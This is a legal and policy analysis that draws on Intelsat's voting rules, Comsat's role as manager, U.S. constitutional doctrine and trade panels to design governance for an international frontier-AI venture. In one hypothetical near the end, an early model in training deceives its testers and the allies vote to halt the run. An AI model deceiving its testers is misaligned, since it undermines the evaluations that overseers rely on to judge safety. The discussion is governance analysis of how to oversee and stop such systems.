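The United States joined both the 1964 agreement and its 1971 replacement on the authority of the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, trace the power to negotiate both to that Act, which let the President call a conference of interested countries. They classify the result as a congressional-executive agreement that Congress had authorized in advance. Rein was a deputy assistant secretary of state when the United States negotiated the second agreement. *Executive Order 11718*, which gave Intelsat legal privileges in 1973, also cites the 1962 Act as the authority for American membership.

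Neither agreement went to the Senate as a treaty. The 1964 agreement came into force on 20 August, the day it opened for signature, which left no time for a vote between signature and legal effect. It needed only two governments to sign without making their signatures conditional on later approval. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists the United States among the governments whose signatures took effect at once. France and Italy were among those that sent their approval in 1965.

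People still called Intelsat's founding agreement a treaty, which it was in the international sense. Even the Senate Commerce Committee (1999) described Intelsat as "treaty-based".

In the 1962 Act, Congress told the President and Comsat to set up a satellite system with other countries, but it did not fix anyone's voting share or say who should manage the system. The executive branch could therefore accept 61% of the votes in 1964, and much less in 1971, under the same statute. This made negotiation easier, but if Congress wanted a say in later changes to an AI venture, it would have to write that into the law, as it did for the IMF and the World Bank.

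### What 61% of the votes could do

Each signatory's quota set its share of Intelsat's costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based the first quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

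| Country | Quota (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 in total |

MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1%, but the annex to the Special Agreement lists 61%, and the quotas add up to 100% only with that figure. The 61% figure also fits the promise of a lasting American majority. New members could receive at most 17% in total, so each founder would keep at least 83% of its original quota. Comsat would therefore keep at least 50.6% (61 × 0.83). Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, short of a majority.

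The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If members could not agree, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions, so Comsat could pass them alone. These decisions included whether a ground station could use the satellites and how much capacity it received, so a member that paid for its own station still needed Comsat's vote to connect it.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. Comsat, the largest member, held 61, so these decisions needed at least 73.5. They included the choice of satellite, the main budget categories, contracts above $500,000, launches, the prices users paid, and Comsat's fee as manager.

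Comsat could reach this total with Britain and France, or with Britain and West Germany. France and West Germany together had 12.2 votes, just too few. The other members could block a decision by withholding more than 26.5 of their 39 votes, which would leave Comsat with fewer than the 12.5 it needed from them. Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Italy together had 26.55, just enough to block.

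The agreement made it harder to block urgent work indefinitely. If the committee had not chosen the satellites for the first worldwide system within 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. The same rule covered budget categories, contracts and launches needed for the early stages of the system.

| Type of decision | Votes needed | Votes Comsat needed from others | Votes that others needed to block |
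|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority of votes cast | None | Could not block by voting |
| The 14 listed kinds | 73.5 | 12.5 | More than 26.5 |
| Some listed decisions after 60 days | 69.5 | 8.5 | More than 30.5 |

The lower margin was 8.5 votes, exactly the combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan. The European members held the other 30.5 votes. If they all opposed a decision, they could delay it for 60 days, but Comsat could then pass it with the support of the three non-European partners. Britain could not supply the required votes alone, because its quota was only 8.4.

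These figures assume that every signatory could vote, but one with a quota below 1.5% could do so only by joining a group whose quotas totaled at least 1.5%. The committee also could not meet unless members holding at least 8.5 votes, not counting Comsat's, attended, so a large enough group could block even ordinary decisions by staying away.

New members weakened the European founders' ability to block decisions. Comsat still needed 12.5 votes from other members to pass a listed decision, while the votes those members held could grow from 39 to about 49. Comsat therefore needed nearly a third of the other members' votes at the start, but only about a quarter once new members had taken their full 17%. If newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of all votes, Comsat could pass any listed decision without Europe, provided every other member agreed.

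MacAskill and Hadshar note that the committee made most decisions unanimously. The distribution of votes could still have influenced those decisions, because members who knew they would lose had little reason to force a vote, and Comsat had a reason to compromise early if it needed 12.5 votes from others.

### Owner, voter and manager

Article VIII of the main agreement made Comsat the manager, under the committee's general policies and specific decisions. Comsat drafted the yearly budget, recommended which satellites to build, and then cast 61 votes on its own proposals. Once the committee approved them, Comsat collected the members' payments, chose the contractors and ran the satellites.

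The other members had some protection. Comsat could not set its own fee or sign a large contract without their votes, and it had to open its accounts to them. Representatives on the committee could demand the information they needed to do their work. Members could nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs, but Comsat had to agree to those the committee selected.

But the other members could not give Comsat an order that it voted against, because it had 61 votes and they had 39. They also had no procedure for replacing it as manager. They had to accept the contracts that Comsat had signed before the agreement opened for signature, and pay their share of its earlier costs.

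Comsat's position also created a conflict between its interests and those of American telephone users. The FCC let Comsat earn a return on its investments, so a larger satellite programme could mean larger profits. This gave Comsat a reason to vote for more satellites even when an undersea cable would have been cheaper.

This did not necessarily lead to bad choices. When the FCC compared plans for Atlantic communications in the 1970s, Comsat's plan, which had no new cable, was the cheapest at about $170 million. The plans that American carriers and European telephone authorities preferred each included a new cable and cost more than $200 million. Elmer Staats, who headed Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reprinted these estimates in *Greater Coordination and a More Effective Policy Needed for International Telecommunications Facilities* (1978), but also reported that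 two outside contractors had found the FCC's analysis flawed.

In 1980 the FCC finished a study of Comsat and proposed adding a government representative to Comsat's delegations to Intelsat. The commission thought this would help represent the public interest and protect Comsat from unjustified accusations of self-dealing. It also wanted to separate the company's research laboratories from Comsat Global, another part of the business.

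Quello (1980), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, doubted that the representative was necessary. He argued that Intelsat was a success by almost any standard, and worried that an official would change Comsat's relationship with its foreign counterparts. Intelsat's success is a fair defence of Comsat's work as manager. But a well-run satellite system could still have cost its users too much, and having an official present would have made that easier to check.

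### How Washington instructed Comsat

The 1962 Act let the President supervise Comsat's foreign dealings but did not expressly require the company to obey him. President Johnson passed this job to the Secretary of State in 1965. The FCC had its own duties under the Act, including deciding whether new satellites were in the public interest, and it claimed the final word on those matters. The State Department thought foreign policy could override the FCC's view.

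In August 1966 the agencies agreed on a procedure that avoided the question. Staats prints it in full:

- Comsat sent the agenda to the State Department, the FCC and a White House telecommunications office at least four weeks before the committee was due to consider it.
- Each agency told the State Department which items needed instructions, and Comsat could not act on those items until it received them.
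- The agencies decided what they wanted, usually in private, although the FCC could hold a public hearing.
- The State Department took their views into account and sent Comsat its instructions.

Agency representatives met with Comsat before each meeting to discuss the American position, and again afterwards to hear what had happened. They kept no minutes. A former FCC official told the auditors that the agencies had deliberately left it unclear who was in charge.

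They also disagreed about whether Comsat had to follow the instructions. A Comsat official accepted that instructions on foreign policy and on permission for new satellites were binding, but said those on technical matters, such as the choice of rocket, were only advice. A White House official pointed out that no statute explicitly gave the President power to issue the instructions. Someone at the State Department thought the legal question mattered less than the fact that the company and the government needed each other.

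Comsat's greatest advantage was information. FCC officials complained that they received too little of it and too late to study it properly. The State Department official thought that Comsat could dominate discussions of detail but that the government was its equal on broad policy. An AI company would probably have an even larger advantage, because officials would struggle to judge a training plan or a safety test without help from the people who designed it.

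The procedure's weaknesses became clear during the purchase of Intelsat V, a new generation of satellites. The FCC worried that Intelsat was buying satellites without an agreed plan for using them. From September 1974 the government told Comsat to press for such a plan, with little effect. In February 1976 Comsat asked the FCC for permission to take part in building seven Intelsat V satellites. That July, Comsat was told to warn Intelsat's board, which had replaced the committee, that Comsat might be unable to support the purchase until members adopted a plan.

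The board was due to decide in September, but the FCC had still not ruled on Comsat's application. On 7 September the State Department told Comsat that the government had "no objection" to a vote in favour. The FCC approved this instruction, although its 1974 policy was to consider such applications before the board voted. Comsat also had to read out a statement that American regulators had not yet authorized its investment, and attach the statement to the record. The government dropped the attachment requirement after Comsat objected that it would confuse other members. The board approved the satellites the same month.

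By March 1978 the FCC still had not ruled. Officials at the State Department, the White House office and Comsat believed the FCC no longer had a real choice. FCC officials replied that they could still control how Comsat used the satellites, but conceded that they had lost control over the design.

The instruction also raised a legal problem, because the agencies had settled it in private, and competitors and customers normally have a right to be heard when the FCC considers a licence. If the instruction had effectively decided the licence, the FCC might have violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A participant in an AI venture could cause the same problem by voting for a training run that still needed an American licence.

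Staats recommended that Congress give the FCC the final word on regulation and the President the final word on foreign policy. Under this proposal, the President could also overrule the FCC if there was a clear and overriding national interest. Comsat would not receive a final instruction to help build a satellite until the FCC had licensed it. Later that year, Congress gave the President authority over the FCC, but only for Inmarsat.

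The licensing recommendation would suit an AI venture, as long as the regulator had a deadline. Without one, an American agency could delay the whole project by failing to decide.

### Whether competitors could sue over Comsat's votes

Comsat's votes could hurt companies that wanted to launch their own satellites. One such company, Alpha Lyracom (trading as Pan American Satellite), accused Comsat of using its position in Intelsat to keep competitors out of the market. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided the case in 1991 (*Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Communications Satellite Corporation*).

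The court held that antitrust law did not apply to Comsat's actions as the American representative in Intelsat. The law could apply to Comsat's separate business as a carrier selling satellite services, so the court let the competitor amend its complaint to cover that business. Comsat later won that part of the case too.

The immunity makes sense because Congress had told Comsat to cooperate with foreign telephone monopolies, and an ordinary company might have broken antitrust law by doing so. But casting the votes and selling the service are hard to separate when the same company does both.

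If an AI company that held the American votes had the same immunity, developers and customers harmed when it delayed a competing model might have no claim against it. Congress could reduce this danger by granting immunity only for votes that followed written government instructions. The company would then be liable for votes it cast on its own initiative, and officials would have to take responsibility for the votes they directed.

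### The new agreements of 1971

The 1964 agreement was meant to be temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the governments were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. They missed that date by three years. The old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the delay prolonged Comsat's majority.

Governments began negotiating in February 1969 and agreed on a text in May 1971. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia became the basis for the draft. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) and a second agreement for the signatories took effect on 12 February 1973.

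| | 1964 agreement | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, falling to no less than 50.6% as new members joined | Based on use of the satellites, with a maximum of 40% |
| Important decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 in some cases after 60 days | Two thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or all but three board members |
| American power to block | Could block alone | Needed three other board members to be sure of blocking |
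| Manager | Comsat, until a new agreement | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own management |
| Owner of the satellites | The signatories jointly | Intelsat |

If use of the satellites entitled any board member to more than 40% of the votes, the others divided the excess equally. Suppose Comsat's use entitled it to 50% and the board had 20 other members. Each would get another half a percentage point, which would mean much more to a member with 1% than to one with 10%.

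With 40% of the votes, Comsat needed another 26.7 percentage points, from at least three other members, to pass an important decision by weighted vote. The others had only 60%, so they could not pass one this way without Comsat. But they could also pass a decision if all but three board members supported it, regardless of their voting shares. Everyone else could therefore outvote Comsat and two allies. This rule already applied when the board approved Intelsat V, so Comsat might not have been able to stop the purchase even if Washington had told it to try.

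The 1971 agreement also created two larger bodies, one for governments and one for signatories, in which each member had one vote. The governments' assembly decided on amendments to the main agreement and could recommend general policies, but it could not take over the board's job of running the satellites. Small countries therefore had a say in amendments, while the members that used the satellites most kept more influence over the business.

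Comsat gave up management gradually. It stayed on as manager under a six-year contract that ended in February 1979. Intelsat appointed a secretary general to handle other administrative work, but he could only observe Comsat's major contract negotiations and could not supervise the company. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of the contract. When it expired, the director general was to hire outside companies for technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still compete for some of its old tasks.

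The United States also gave up some of Intelsat's protection from competition. Rein and Frank explain that in 1964 the United States had essentially secured a promise from members not to authorize competing systems. Under the 1971 agreement, a member could set up another international system after consulting the governments' assembly about possible technical interference and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The assembly could only make recommendations. Systems built solely for national security were exempt.

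American law protected Intelsat more strongly. In 1981 the State Department advised the FCC to allow competing international services only if Intelsat could not provide them or would be clearly uneconomical or impractical to use. The FCC later approved a service between the United States and Jamaica because it was cheaper than Intelsat's. In 1988 a federal appeals court set aside that approval, holding that a lower price was not enough. Even a weak international commitment can therefore restrict American companies if domestic law supports it.

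### Adapting the rules to an AI venture

The two-level structure would suit an AI venture because each government could choose and instruct its own participant. The founders should copy a rule from 1971 that let a government replace its signatory or take over the role itself. If an American AI company went bankrupt or refused to follow instructions, the United States could replace it without leaving the venture.

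Intelsat's margin would have to be smaller in MacAskill's design. Comsat needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes, or about 32%. MacAskill gives the eight other founders only 15% between them, so a margin of 12.5 percentage points would let any founder with more than 2.5% block a decision alone. An equivalent margin would be about 4.8 points. This rule would give more influence to the allies that contributed most, whereas MacAskill's requirement for two thirds of the founders gives New Zealand the same weight as Japan.

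The 60-day rule would work for budgets and computing contracts, where a long dispute could leave expensive chips idle. It would be dangerous for decisions to deploy a model or release its weights. Members might object because safety tests had gone badly, and waiting 60 days would not make the model safer. Those decisions should require the full majority however long the dispute lasts.

The United States would probably want to keep its 1964 power to block such decisions on its own, at least at first. It could accept the 1971 voting rules for ordinary business but still require its consent before other members release the weights. The allies could reasonably ask for a date to renegotiate the rest. They should also ask for a consequence if the talks run late, such as an automatic cut in the American vote share.

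The venture should hire its manager separately, for a fixed term, and let the other members approve the fee and replace the manager for poor work. If the best laboratory also held the American votes, it should at least abstain from votes on its own contracts. The members would need their own technical staff from the start, with the right to inspect the manager's work. Intelsat's first secretary general could only watch Comsat negotiate, which would be too little oversight of a company training a frontier model.

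An exemption for national security would cause more trouble in an AI venture than it did in 1971. Governments could usually tell a military satellite network from a commercial one, but a model trained for the armed forces might match the venture's own at writing software or doing research. If the Defense Department could train such models freely, the allies might end up paying for a system inferior to the department's.

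## Constitutional limits on an international board's decisions

Even if the allies won a vote on the venture's board, American companies and officials might not have to obey the result. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and puts the President in charge of carrying out the laws. A board that includes foreign governments answers to neither, so an American who disliked one of its decisions could argue that Congress could not give it that power.

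This argument is weak if the board manages the venture's own computers, but strong if it gives orders to an American company that never joined. A board that told the armed forces how to use a model would face a separate objection, because the President commands them. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by having an American official issue any order that affects outsiders, but the allies would then need that official to agree with them.

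### How much power Congress can give away

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and courts have inferred that Congress cannot pass it on to anyone else. Under this rule, called the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may still leave details to an agency if the law provides an "intelligible principle" that makes clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down laws for giving federal officials too much discretion, both times in 1935.

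In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the test to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund. Congress set no maximum for their payments and told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient". An advocacy group argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress had to set a numerical limit. Six justices disagreed and held that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the law also specified who should benefit and what kinds of service the fund could support.

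A law on frontier AI could pass this test fairly easily. For example, Congress might let a regulator stop training runs above a certain size if they posed a serious risk of helping people make biological weapons. But three justices dissented in the FCC case, so Congress would be wise to make the standard more specific than the majority required.

The courts are stricter when Congress gives power to people outside the government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the others. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* traces the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts the use of congressional power by private parties, to this case. The Court objected especially to letting producers regulate businesses whose interests conflicted with their own.

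Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in 1940.

The FCC's fund raised a similar issue, because a private non-profit company runs it and estimates the costs that determine what each telecommunications company pays. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement too. The FCC appoints the non-profit's directors, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. The challengers complained that the FCC almost always accepted the estimates, but the Court replied that this did not matter so long as the estimates "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so".

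Neither line of cases clearly covers an international board. Allied governments are neither private businesses nor part of the US government, and Congress has less control over them than over a coal company. A judge would have good reason to treat the board at least as strictly as the coal producers, especially if the venture sold models in competition with the companies it regulated. The safest solution is the one Congress adopted for coal, in which outsiders make proposals and an American agency decides.

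### Who can hold federal office

The Appointments Clause requires the President to nominate the most senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint more junior ones. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and later cases, an officer is someone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law. Congress cannot give that authority to people appointed in any other way.

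The allies' representatives could not meet this requirement, because their own governments would choose them. The usual defence is that such representatives do not need an American appointment, since their authority comes from an international agreement. This is plausible for the IMF, whose board mainly decides what the IMF does with its own resources. It is much less plausible if a federal statute requires American companies to obey the venture's board, because the board's power over those companies would then come from federal law.

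The American representative is an easier case. The President nominates the American executive director at the IMF and the Senate confirms the choice, and Congress could require the same for an AI venture.

Congress might give the American vote on the board to a chartered company, as it did with Comsat. Whether the company's directors would be federal officers depends mostly on what the company can do. Shareholders elected most of Comsat's directors, and electing directors this way is unlikely to cause a constitutional problem if they only raise money, hire staff and sign contracts. If an AI company's directors could also license or punish other developers, they would be exercising federal authority and would need a proper appointment. An appeals court found a similar fault in the law on Amtrak's performance standards because it let an arbitrator without a valid appointment settle disputes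 over the standards.

A director who votes on an international board to release a model is making a business decision for a part-owner, but is also deciding how the United States uses its power in the venture. The courts do not appear to have settled whether that counts as significant federal authority. Congress could avoid the question by giving the vote to a Senate-confirmed official and leaving the company to run the business.

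### The President's power to dismiss officials

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for an earlier commissioner. Courts at first applied that decision broadly to members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

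In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to dismiss at will the officials who help exercise it. He wrote that an agency carrying out a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Federal Trade Commission does this when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court.

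The Court left room for some exceptions. It did not decide whether the rule applies to the Federal Reserve, which may follow the tradition of the early national banks. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a separate ruling, issued the same day, that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case. Roberts also pointed out that Congress has chartered bodies that do not necessarily have executive power, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. A chartered AI company that only trained and sold models could argue that it belonged in this group, but it would probably lose that argument if it also enforced limits on its competitors.

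The decision makes it harder to reassure the allies. Congress might have hoped to give decisions about outside companies to an independent American regulator whose members no president could dismiss for disagreeing. The Court would now probably strike down that protection and leave the regulator in place, as it has in similar cases, so the allies would be dealing with officials the President controlled. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

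The Court's decision also strengthens the objection to the international board. If a president must be able to dismiss an American commissioner who enforces a law against companies, it is hard to see how Congress could give the same job to a Dutch or Japanese official whom no president can dismiss. Supporters of the board could reply that foreign officials are not the President's subordinates and that the Court did not consider international bodies. But they would then be conceding that people outside the executive branch were enforcing American law, which is what opponents object to.

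### The pesticide decision

The court decision closest to the AI problem concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the main treaty on ozone, agreed in 1997 that developed countries would stop producing and using it by 2005. The members could still exempt uses they jointly considered critical.

In 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for critical uses, of which up to 7,659 tons could be newly produced. They had also agreed that countries should take existing stocks into account and do everything feasible to reduce the amount they needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorized all 7,659 tons without subtracting existing US stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the exemption. It also let farmers and others without a critical use draw on those stocks.

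The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked a court to overturn the EPA's rule. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the group could sue because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer as a result of the rule. But the group lost because the decisions of the treaty's member countries were not law that an American court could enforce.

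Judge Raymond Randolph saw a constitutional problem with treating decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as law. Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or have allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He avoided ruling on this by interpreting the Protocol as a continuing political commitment. He gave the example of a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If its members later agreed on a maximum speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would say that they had made American law.

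Randolph held only that later agreements of this kind are not law "without congressional action". He did not decide what would happen if Congress clearly made them binding. Judge Harry Edwards wrote separately that the court had not ruled on the judgments of international tribunals. Two years later, the Supreme Court decided in *Medellín* that one such judgment was not automatically enforceable, though it also left Congress free to act.

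The law professor Julian Ku, whose work Randolph had cited, called the ruling "potentially important" in *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. A critic objected in another post on the blog, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), that the EPA now seemed free to ignore the limits on exemptions without legal consequences. The critic expected other members of the Protocol to disagree, and feared that courts would treat the decisions of other international organisations the same way. Allies in an AI venture should expect American courts to treat its board's decisions this way too.

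American law on methyl bromide suggests how Congress could handle changes to an AI training limit. Congress defined the Montreal Protocol to include later adjustments by its members, but it told the EPA not to regulate methyl bromide more strictly than the Protocol's schedule in effect on 21 October 1998. For the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, Congress could accept later changes in advance, bar rules stricter than the limit in effect on a set date, or let an American regulator decide.

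| What the statute adopts | Who can change the limit for American companies | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on a fixed date | Congress | The limit could soon be out of date |
| Whatever limit the board sets in future | The board | A court might find the arrangement unconstitutional |
| A standard that a regulator applies to the board's proposals | The regulator | The regulator might reject a change that the allies want |

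The third approach is best, because it can keep up with the technology without giving the board direct power over American companies.

### Trade panels that replace American courts

The United States already lets panels chosen partly by other governments review some decisions of its agencies. The Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission decide whether to put extra duties on imports that are unfairly cheap or subsidised. Companies normally challenge these decisions in federal court, but since the 1988 trade agreement with Canada, a company in a case about Canadian goods has been able to ask for a binational panel instead. NAFTA extended the system to Mexico, and the 2020 agreement that replaced NAFTA kept it.

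The United States and the other country choose the panel's members together, and the US Trade Representative appoints the American candidates. As the D.C. Circuit explained in a case about Canadian lumber, the panel applies the law of the importing country. When the panel reviews an American decision, it asks whether the agency followed American law. If the agency did not, the panel sends the decision back, and the agency must act consistently with the panel's ruling.

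In *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton*, a D.C. Circuit case, a non-profit group argued that the panels infringed American sovereignty and violated the Appointments Clause, the right to due process, and Article III, which gives federal judicial power to the courts. Garman and Bell conclude that the panels may be unconstitutional on these grounds.

But the courts dismissed the main challenges without deciding whether the objections were right. The non-profit's case failed in 1997 for lack of standing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System*. Only companies and others that took part in a panel's case can challenge the system, and they must sue within 30 days of official notice that the panel has finished. A group of American lumber producers challenged it in 2006, but the court found that it lacked jurisdiction, according to Harvard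 Law School's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Challenge to NAFTA* (2006).

The trade panels' long survival is only limited evidence that an AI venture's board would be constitutional. A trade panel checks whether an American agency followed existing American law, whereas an AI board would decide which training runs were too dangerous. The panels also deal with import duties, an area where Congress has especially broad powers.

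Congress did allow the President to accept the panels' rulings on behalf of the United States if a court holds that Congress cannot make them binding. The agencies must then follow the accepted rulings. An AI statute could have a similar backup, so that a successful lawsuit would not leave the venture without a way to put its decisions into effect.

### The scholars' disagreement

Ku argued in 2000 that giving federal power to international organisations could bypass the Constitution's rules on who makes and carries out the law. Curtis Bradley raised similar concerns in 2003 and proposed that courts presume that international decisions have no direct effect in American law. Congress or the executive branch would then have to put each decision into effect and take responsibility for it.

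In 2004, Edward Swaine took the nondelegation objection seriously but was less worried about the consequences. The Constitution divides power partly to keep the national government from becoming too powerful. Giving some power to an international body can serve the same purpose, although it may make it harder for voters to influence the decisions.

In 2003, David Golove defended giving international bodies the power to make decisions as a legitimate use of the treaty power. Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that critics paid too much attention to the loss of sovereignty and too little to what countries gain. A country exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to let an international body decide something, and it can often limit the body's powers or leave.

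Hathaway's argument is convincing for decisions about a venture's own business, because each member has agreed to share those decisions in return for a share of the benefits. It is weaker for decisions that affect a company outside the venture. The US government may have consented to the board's authority, but the company has not, and its American shareholders and employees cannot vote out the foreign governments on the board. The courts have so far come closer to Bradley's approach, since both *Medellín* and the pesticide case required further American action before an international decision could have legal effect.

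### If the allies vote to halt a training run

Suppose the venture is training a model at a jointly owned datacentre in Texas. An early version deceives its testers, and the allies vote to stop the run while the United States wants to continue. MacAskill's design gives the United States a majority of votes, so the allies could win only if the founders had adopted a special voting rule. The allies might also stop the run without a vote by using the kill switches in his design.

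The board would get its authority from the founding agreement and from its contracts with the datacentre's operator. Congress would have to authorize the American participant to join and to put its money or equipment under shared control, much as it did for the IMF and the World Bank.

The nondelegation objection would be weak because the board would manage the venture's property, not regulate outsiders. An objection based on presidential control would be stronger if a federal agency owned the American share of the computers or federal employees ran them, because the allies would then in effect be giving orders to people who work for the President.

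The venture could reduce this problem by owning the computers and hiring a private company to run them. The contract would require the company to stop when the board told it to. Congress could expressly approve this arrangement and list acceptable reasons for a halt, such as a failed safety test or a security breach.

If stopping the run required a separate American order, the United States could keep it going by refusing to issue one. Judicial review would also need limits. A contractor that lost money should be able to claim compensation, but a judge should not be able to restart the run before the board has dealt with the safety problem.

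No court seems to have decided whether a mostly foreign group of board members can control federally owned computers on American soil. If the President told the operators to ignore their vote, a judge might be unwilling to intervene, so a working kill switch would probably protect the allies better than a lawsuit.

### If the board orders an outside company to stop

Even if the founding agreement were a treaty, the board would almost certainly need authority under a federal statute to order an American company with no connection to the venture to stop a training run above the limit.

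The strongest objection would be that the board was enforcing federal law even though the President could not appoint or dismiss most of its members. If the venture sold its own models, the company could also object that a competitor was regulating it, as the coal producers and Amtrak had tried to regulate their competitors.

Congress could answer most of these objections by making the board's decision a request to an American regulator:

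1. The board sends the regulator its evidence that the run is dangerous.
2. The regulator tells the company about the request and lets it respond.
3. The regulator decides whether the run meets the standard in the statute and, if it does, issues its own order with reasons.
4. The company can challenge the order in a federal court.

In an emergency, the regulator could order a short pause first and hear from the company within a few days. Judges could examine secret test results or allied intelligence in private.

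The board could still do much of the investigation. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with the power to gather information, which does not always count as executive power. The board's scientists could therefore study the company's published results or, with the company's consent, test its models. If the company refused, an American agency would have to use its own legal powers to get the evidence.

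The regulator could agree with the board every time without breaking the private nondelegation rule, as the FCC case shows. But it would still have to justify its decision by more than the board's vote, because courts can overturn a federal agency's order if the agency has not given good reasons for it.

The regulator should also have to approve each request explicitly. The FCC's rules treat a payment rate as approved if the agency does not change it within 14 days of publication. The Supreme Court accepted this partly because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the rate itself. If the board's order took effect because the regulator had not responded, a court would have more reason to find that the board had made the decision.

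The allies would take a risk, because the President could dismiss a regulator who agreed with them. They could ask the United States to promise to decide on their requests within a fixed time and to explain any refusal in writing. They could also reserve the right to suspend their payments if it repeatedly rejected well-supported requests.

No court has decided whether Congress could bypass the regulator and make the board's orders directly binding on American companies. The court in the pesticide case raised serious doubts but did not resolve the question. It is also unclear whether training a model counts as speech under the First Amendment. If it does, even a purely American order to stop training could be harder to defend.

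### If the allies veto a military use

Suppose the United States is at war and wants to use the joint model to choose targets, but the allies refuse. If the allies hold parts of the key needed to decrypt the model, they can withhold those parts without any authority under American law.

Britain has had this kind of power over American weapons. In 1952 the two governments agreed to decide jointly on any emergency use of American bases in Britain. When the United States stationed Thor nuclear missiles there later in the decade, Britain held the launch key and the United States held the key that armed the warheads.

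A legal veto matters more if the American armed forces already have a usable copy of the model. As commander in chief, the president could promise not to use the model without the allies' consent, much as Roosevelt promised Britain in the Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb. A later president could withdraw the promise.

Congress could try to make the promise last by putting it in a statute. The Constitution empowers Congress to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, so it could refuse to pay for the model or ban certain uses of it. A law that let foreign governments decide case by case how the model could be used during a war would be more vulnerable. The President's strongest objection would be that it interfered with command of the armed forces. The Justice Department argued in 1996 that Congress could not forbid the President to put American troops under the operational control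 of a United Nations commander, because choosing who directs troops in the field is the President's job. By that reasoning, Congress would find it even harder to impose a foreign veto on an unwilling president.

A president who ignored the statute would still be in the weakest position under Jackson's test from the steel case, because Congress would have opposed the action. The result might depend on how the law was written. Congress would have a better case for banning a whole category of uses, such as launching nuclear weapons without human approval, than for requiring allied consent for each attack.

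The drafting that works for outside companies would not help much with the armed forces, because the President can already give them a separate American order, and that order would be the cause of the dispute. A statutory standard could narrow the veto, but judges are usually reluctant to review military operations, and it would be hard to find anyone with standing to sue. No court appears to have ruled on whether Congress can give another country a veto over how the United States uses a weapon.

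A more realistic agreement would license the United States to use the model for specified military purposes and require it to consult the allies about any others. The President could override an objection in writing after telling the allies and Congress. The allies could then withhold updates and access to the next model. To prevent the use altogether, they would have to keep the armed forces from getting a complete copy of the model.

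## Getting permission to share models and technical data with allies

The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November 2026. The same day, the Commerce Department released export controls that affected three of those partners. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send many advanced AI chips to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and Israeli chip designers without prior approval face immediate disruption.

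The declaration was not binding, so the United States broke no legal commitment. But even a binding agreement would not normally license an export. It might oblige the US government to share a model, but a company that handed over controlled weights without a licence would still break American law. Employees who did so deliberately could face up to 20 years in prison.

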